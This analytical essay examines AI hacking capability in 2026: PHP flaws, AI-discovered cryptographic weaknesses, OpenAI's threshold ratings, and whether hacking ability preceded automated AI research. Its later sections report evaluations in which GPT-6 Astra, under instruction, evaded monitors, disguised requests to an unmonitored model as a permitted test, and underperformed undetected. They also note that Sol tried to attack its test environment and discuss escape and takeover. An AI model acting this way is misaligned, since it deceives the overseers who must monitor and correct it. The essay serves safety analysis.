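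It is hard to say how much credit the defenders deserve. Giving the big hosts early fixes probably protected many websites, but Whittaker and Sanabria both think luck played a large part, because the flaws were very difficult to exploit. As far as Sanabria could tell, none of the public exploits worked. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly had one that worked reliably on ordinary servers but didn't release it. Defenders can't count on such luck for much longer if anyone with a good enough model can write the exploit.

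On November 19, PHP's maintainers patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, including one left by an incomplete October fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The PHP flaws were mistakes in one program, so an update to that program could fix them. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method can't be patched, so people have to replace the method in every program that uses it.

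On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they did not name the affected methods or explain how they had found the weaknesses. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that they had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

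Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moved earlier. Three days before the announcement, the US government had urged organisations to speed up the same move. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and two other companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

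In some ways this is the best case for defenders. Companies that wanted the problem fixed found it and reported it, and a replacement was ready. The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world was already changing its standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility of AI undermining all the hard problems cryptography relies on.

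The case also shows how slow the last step can be. Two of the richest AI companies know exactly what is wrong and still need months to change their own systems. Most organisations know less and will take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, changing methods won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

The two companies also cannot assume that only they will know about the weaknesses they find. Each found weaknesses without the other's help, and both point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The PHP reports of August 11 are another example of two teams finding the same problem, although the coincidence is less striking because Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI.

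### When only the developer has the model

Attackers and defenders are roughly evenly matched when both have similar models. But at first only the company that made a new model has it, and during that time no bank, software maintainer or government agency has anything as good. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find software flaws for about a month before the company announced it. By then the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

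On August 7, 2026, almost four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's internal precautions. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored everything it did as an agent, and paused any work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

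Three days later, OpenAI gave approved defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new model that the company rated one level lower. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders had been struggling with models that refused legitimate security work. The new access helped with this, but defenders still had weaker tools than OpenAI had in-house. When OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, it planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

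A developer's lead can help everyone if the developer uses it to find and report flaws. The lead is dangerous if a thief or rogue employee gets hold of the model, or if the model starts attacking systems itself. The rest of the world's software would then be only about as secure as earlier models and human experts had made it. The claim that defenders have the same skill as attackers is therefore weakest for an AI researcher that exists only inside one company, as the first superhuman one probably will.

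Early access reduces this problem by letting defenders start the slow steps sooner, but it doesn't make those steps much faster. Fixing PHP took 71 days even with a proven attack and people working around the clock, and many servers were still unpatched at the end of October. A head start of a few weeks is enough to find many flaws and fix some, but probably not to get the fixes installed everywhere. Delaying the public release gives defenders more time only if they have a model of the same strength in the meantime. Otherwise, the delay mostly extends the period in which only the developer has the skill.

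The developer is also a defender, since its network is the first one that an AI working there could attack. It can have the new model search that network for flaws, much as OpenAI had Astra attack the kinds of software it uses to contain its models. It can also install fixes without waiting for others. But it would be relying on the model to report every flaw it finds, and a model trying to escape would benefit from leaving some out. The company could check the work with older models and human experts, but they might well miss the same flaws.

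## Which capability came first, and what is left of the gap

A developer with sole access to a new model also assesses how dangerous it is. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework in three categories: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, the company's term for speeding up AI research. Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI publishes the ratings, so they give a fairly clear record of the order in which its models gained these abilities.

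When GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. At face value, this is nearly the opposite of a research-first profile, but the ratings have very different requirements.

### What the thresholds require

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
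| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

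The wording for High cybersecurity and for both levels of self-improvement comes from the framework's April 2025 version.

OpenAI's models reached a High rating in biology first. The company announced in June 2025 that its models were close to that rating, and in July it began treating ChatGPT agent, an assistant that could operate a web browser, as High. OpenAI dates its first High model in cybersecurity to February 2026. On July 9, it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in both categories but below High in self-improvement. Sol was not Critical in cybersecurity because it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1.

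This order probably reflects a low threshold for High in biology rather than how closely each ability depends on coding, since biology is the furthest of the three from programming. Models learn a great deal of biology from papers and textbooks, and a novice doesn't need much help to be better off than before. The date a model crosses a threshold therefore depends on where the developer set the threshold, as well as on how fast the ability grew.

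The pass marks on individual tests vary just as much. One of the four tests for High biology has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI's indicative threshold, the score it treats as a warning sign, is 31 percent, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 56 percent. On one of the AI research tests, it scored 78 percent, which was below the pass mark.

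### How OpenAI tests for self-improvement

That research test contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, without hints about what to look for. OpenAI considers debugging a key research skill because a bug can waste a lot of computing power and delay results.

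Astra's 78.05 percent corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, so the pass mark must be above 32. Astra may have missed it by one bug or by several. The score is also imprecise because there are so few bugs. A model that solves 32 of 41 could have a true success rate from about 63 to 88 percent.

Four other tests cover different parts of the work:

- In KernelGen, the model writes fast low-level routines for OpenAI's own AI hardware.
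- In NanoGPT, it speeds up the training of a small language model on one chip. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, so it needs little more than a quarter of the original time.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it has one chip and five hours to improve an existing model's score on a benchmark, and it chooses the training data and the method.
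- MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 machine-learning competition problems.

Astra beat Sol at NanoGPT and did well on the low-level routines. But OpenAI points out that tuning a small training run doesn't show that a model could plan and operate a run at the scale of the company's leading models.

These are mostly tests of engineering. The model makes many choices, but someone else has already decided what is worth improving and how to measure it, so the tests measure little of the model's research taste. This fits the definition of High, which compares the model to an assistant. A model could therefore cross the threshold largely through coding skill and still be far from superhuman at AI research.

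### Did hacking come first?

Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in self-improvement 77 days after OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers this model and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not reach that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to do so. Both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports.

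At OpenAI, Critical hacking ability came about eleven weeks before High research ability, at least among released models. GPT-6.2 Sol is a second model that OpenAI considers Critical at hacking but below High at research, which makes the pattern a little more convincing.

The obvious objection is that the thresholds are not on one scale, and High self-improvement may be the harder one to reach even though it looks easier on paper. Technology companies employ thousands of mid-career engineers and very few people who can break into a hardened browser. To have the effect of a good engineer on every researcher's work, though, a model has to do hundreds of dull tasks dependably, and a research assistant that is right one time in ten is a nuisance. A model can be a dangerous hacker without being reliable, because an attacker who succeeds that rarely can still do a lot of damage.

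If that is right, the eleven weeks are little evidence of whether Astra was "better" at hacking than at research, a comparison that is hard even to define. But the order that matters here doesn't depend on a common scale, because the research-first picture is about AI that is superhuman at research, a much higher bar than High self-improvement. If Critical hacking counts as dangerous, a model with dangerous hacking ability was on sale in September 2026, before OpenAI had released a model that reached even High in self-improvement.

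Someone could reject this by requiring superhuman ability for both milestones. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, so it is not clearly a superhuman hacker, and both milestones might then still be in the future. That position is consistent, but it gives up much of the gap's appeal, which was the hope of a period when an AI researcher could not get through its own company's defences. An AI can get through those defences without being the best hacker in the world.

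The dates are rough, which matters because the gap is only eleven weeks. OpenAI had concluded by August 7 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and the model presumably had the ability before anyone tested for it. The words "externally released" also allow for an earlier internal model that had already reached High in self-improvement.

Low scores can also mislead if a model deliberately underperforms. When testers told Astra to do this, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. A model that did this uninstructed would look weaker at research and biology than it was, but it couldn't fake hacking skill, because a program checks whether the exploit works. Hacking would therefore seem to have come first even if it hadn't. The test shows only that Astra can underperform undetected when asked, so it is just a reason for caution.

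Other companies' ratings don't settle the order either, because each company divides up the dangers differently. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. Its policy at the time had thresholds for AI research but no formal one for hacking. Google DeepMind had thresholds for both. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the full threshold for hacking or for AI research. This fits the order at OpenAI, but an early warning on a much older model is weak evidence. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is better evidence, since the company was worried about hacking by a model that was far from being able to replace its researchers.

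### Biological design barely moved

Hacking improved a great deal from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If one general ability were behind every capability, biology should have improved too. In OpenAI's tests for Critical biology, models have to predict or design things that would normally take laboratory work. The table gives the better score where OpenAI tested more than one version of Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative threshold |
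|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will package properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Designing DNA that binds certain proteins | 13.7% | 11.3% | 90% |

In the first test, the model gets 5,000 variants of a virus shell with their measured results and has to rank 1,100 others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a simple baseline using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. Astra had web access and could write and run its own analysis programs, but its better programming seems to have given it no advantage over Sol.

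Only the human protein test shows a clear gain. The DNA test deserves the least weight, because it scores designs by another program's predictions and OpenAI is retiring it. Astra also missed the threshold on a newer test of predicting how a virus and the DNA of its bacterial host evolve together.

Performance did improve on biology tasks that consisted of programming. The nonprofit SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI programs from published papers. Astra's version reached 83 percent of the published performance and Sol's reached 69 percent. On a separate test of knowledge about human pathogens, the two scored nearly the same, with Astra at 65.9 percent and Sol at 66.5 percent. This pattern seems similar to the one in Project Fetch, in which Claude Opus 4.7 was excellent at programming the robot dog but poor at controlling a ball.

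In terms of the factor model, much of the jump from Sol to Astra was probably specific to working with computers. Slow feedback may also hold back progress in biology, since a model can check an exploit in seconds but can check a prediction about a virus only by getting someone to run an experiment. Noise in the laboratory data may keep any predictor from scoring much higher on some of these tests, though OpenAI set the thresholds after consulting experts, who presumably thought higher scores were possible.

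The next generation was similar. Mowshowitz reads the GPT-6.2 results as a slight decline on the tests for High biology and a small net gain on those for Critical, though he worries that the models may be underperforming on purpose. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes new OpenAI tests of skills closer to a scientist's daily work. One uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model must estimate how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In another, the model must invent new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for novelty and accuracy. If AI research skill carries over to biology, it will probably show up in tests like these before it does in predictions about virus shells.

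### Calculating the gap

The gap has to be worked out separately for each capability:

gap for X = date X crosses its threshold − date AI research crosses its threshold

A positive gap means research came first. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the scores are on an imaginary scale.

| Capability | Score now | Points gained per month | Threshold | Crosses in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
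| AI research | 60 | 2 | 100 | Month 20 | – |
| Hacking | 70 | 2 | 90 | Month 10 | −10 months |
| Biological design | 40 | 1 | 70 | Month 30 | +10 months |

Hacking and research improve at the same speed in this example, but hacking reaches its threshold first because it starts higher and its threshold is lower. Biological design comes last because it starts low and improves slowly. An AI that crossed the research threshold in month 20 would already be dangerous at hacking but not yet at biological design.

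The hacking result depends heavily on the threshold. If we raise it from 90 to 120, models don't reach it until month 25 and the gap becomes +5 months, even though their abilities haven't changed. People who disagree about whether a gap exists may therefore agree about what the models can do but disagree about how much hacking ability is dangerous.

The table also assumes that progress continues at the same pace after AI takes over the research, although the purpose of automating research is to speed it up. Suppose that everything improves three times as fast from month 20 onward. Biological design has reached 60 by then and needs another 10 points. At 3 points a month, the gap shrinks from ten months to a little over three. The gap for the higher hacking threshold shrinks from five months to less than two.

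Laboratory work would slow this down. If half of those ten months is spent growing cells and waiting for results, and only the other half speeds up threefold, biological design takes 5 + 5/3 months, or a little under seven. Positive gaps should therefore last longest for abilities that depend on slow physical experiments, which probably include sabotaging a well-protected factory. Faster progress doesn't change a negative gap, because the other capability has already arrived.

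OpenAI's ratings, used in place of the invented numbers, give a gap of −77 days for Critical hacking and about −16 months for helping novices in biology. The hacking gap is more negative if the research threshold is superhuman ability. The gap for Critical biology is positive if measured from High self-improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra crossed that threshold in November without being Critical in biology.

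### Less warning and a harder security problem

A bank or government that expected automated AI research to come before AI hacking might reasonably have planned to worry about hacking once a company announced that its models were doing the research. At OpenAI, that warning would have come eleven weeks late even if the trigger were High self-improvement, and later still if it were anything more demanding.

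Watching hacking ability directly works better, but it doesn't give much notice. On July 9 OpenAI's best released model was below Critical in cybersecurity. On August 7, 29 days later, the company announced that its next model might reach Critical, which it had concluded only the night before. It released that model less than four weeks after the announcement, and few large organisations can replace old equipment or rearrange a network in that time.

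The bigger change is inside the company, where an AI doing research has to read the code, start training runs and use the company's computers. It therefore already has much of the access that an outside attacker would need to gain. If it could not hack, permissions and sandboxes would contain it fairly well, but a model with Astra's skills may be able to get past them. OpenAI accepts that the danger from a model's own unauthorised actions applies during development as well as after release.

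Guarding against this has already slowed OpenAI's research. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen the systems it trains on. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of Astra and requires new versions to pass alignment tests before staff can use them.

OpenAI also tested how well its monitoring would catch a saboteur. Researchers rebuilt some of the company's internal services in an isolated environment and gave Astra an ordinary coding task, along with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as switching off monitoring or copying protected model weights. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that could read only its reasoning. A highly sensitive monitor that could also read its actions caught nearly everything. OpenAI's real monitoring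 system did less well, and in some cases did not rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team.

In one case, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described this as a permitted test. The description misled even a specialised monitor that had access to everything Astra did. A human engineer might well have missed the deception too, because the change looked like the benchmark work around it. Research skill and hacking skill are hardest to separate in cases like this, because a good researcher knows what a normal experiment looks like and can disguise an abnormal one.

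These tests measured ability, because Astra was following instructions. The evidence on willingness is more reassuring. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Sol tried to in 56 percent of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test in response to the Hugging Face incident, and Astra may have recognised that it was a test. The improvement is still large, and Astra may have been safer for a laboratory to run than Sol despite being the more capable hacker. But a laboratory that relies on this is relying on alignment, whereas in the research-first picture the AI couldn't break out even if it tried.

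*AI 2027* and similar forecasts warn of one company pulling ahead in secret, and hacking ability makes such a lead harder to present as harmless. A company whose AI could only do research could describe its lead to its government and rivals as a scientific advantage. If the same AI can also break into most networks, the company has an offensive weapon, whatever it intends to do with it. Rivals then have more reason to steal the model or rush their own, and governments have more reason to step in early.

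Some safety proposals have this order backwards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, developers protect their critical AI software from theft by AI systems as well as by people. It also recommends tools to detect internal AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. The advice is good, but hacking ability should be the trigger for the protections against theft, because an AI that can steal its own weights is a problem even if it can't improve them.

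It may have helped that hacking ability came first. OpenAI tightened its internal security in the summer of 2026 because its models had broken into another company and because Astra was approaching Critical. Much of that security was in place by the time GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement. If research ability had come first, the company might have run AI researchers for months behind weaker defences, with no embarrassing incident to make it improve security. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI's monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most, but they are better than those it had in June.

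### The reply from those who expect research first

People who expect research to come first can accept all this and still think research is the threshold to watch. An AI that is better at AI research can make the next model better at biology, persuasion, robotics and hacking, while better hacking does not by itself improve the other abilities. In the invented example, every other ability began improving faster when research crossed its threshold, and none did when hacking crossed its threshold. A forecaster interested in how fast the world will change therefore has good reason to concentrate on research.

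Hacking also multiplies other abilities a little. An AI or a company can break into data centres to steal computing power, or into a rival's systems to steal its best model. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-2 helped the Chinese company more than months of its own research would have. But a thief can only copy what somebody has already built, and can use stolen computing power only until the owner notices.

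They can also reply that crossing a threshold is not the same as gaining a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to overcome everyone else. Such an advantage is close to Bostrom's bar for a superpower, and Astra is far below it. Astra needed 41 hours and dozens of helper copies to break into one up-to-date browser, and OpenAI then reported the flaws to the people who could fix them. A Critical model has been on the market since September and nobody has used it to take over the world's computers, although OpenAI's safeguards and the limits on who can use its strongest cyber abilities are part of the reason.

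*Decisive* hacking could still come after superhuman research, but the gap could be very short. If AI researchers speed up everything, they speed up hacking too. Hacking would already be at a high level by then, and it offers quick feedback and requires no laboratory work. *AI 2027* has no gap, since Agent-4 becomes superhuman at both in the same two months.

The two sides may disagree more about what they wanted the gap for than about dates. If hacking comes first, that matters little for predicting when AI progress will accelerate, but it matters more to someone who was counting on a few months with a brilliant AI researcher that couldn't harm anyone. The remaining months protect mainly against misuse of biology and attacks on physical equipment. The company would still have to keep an AI that is a capable hacker inside its own network, and do its safety research with that AI's help.
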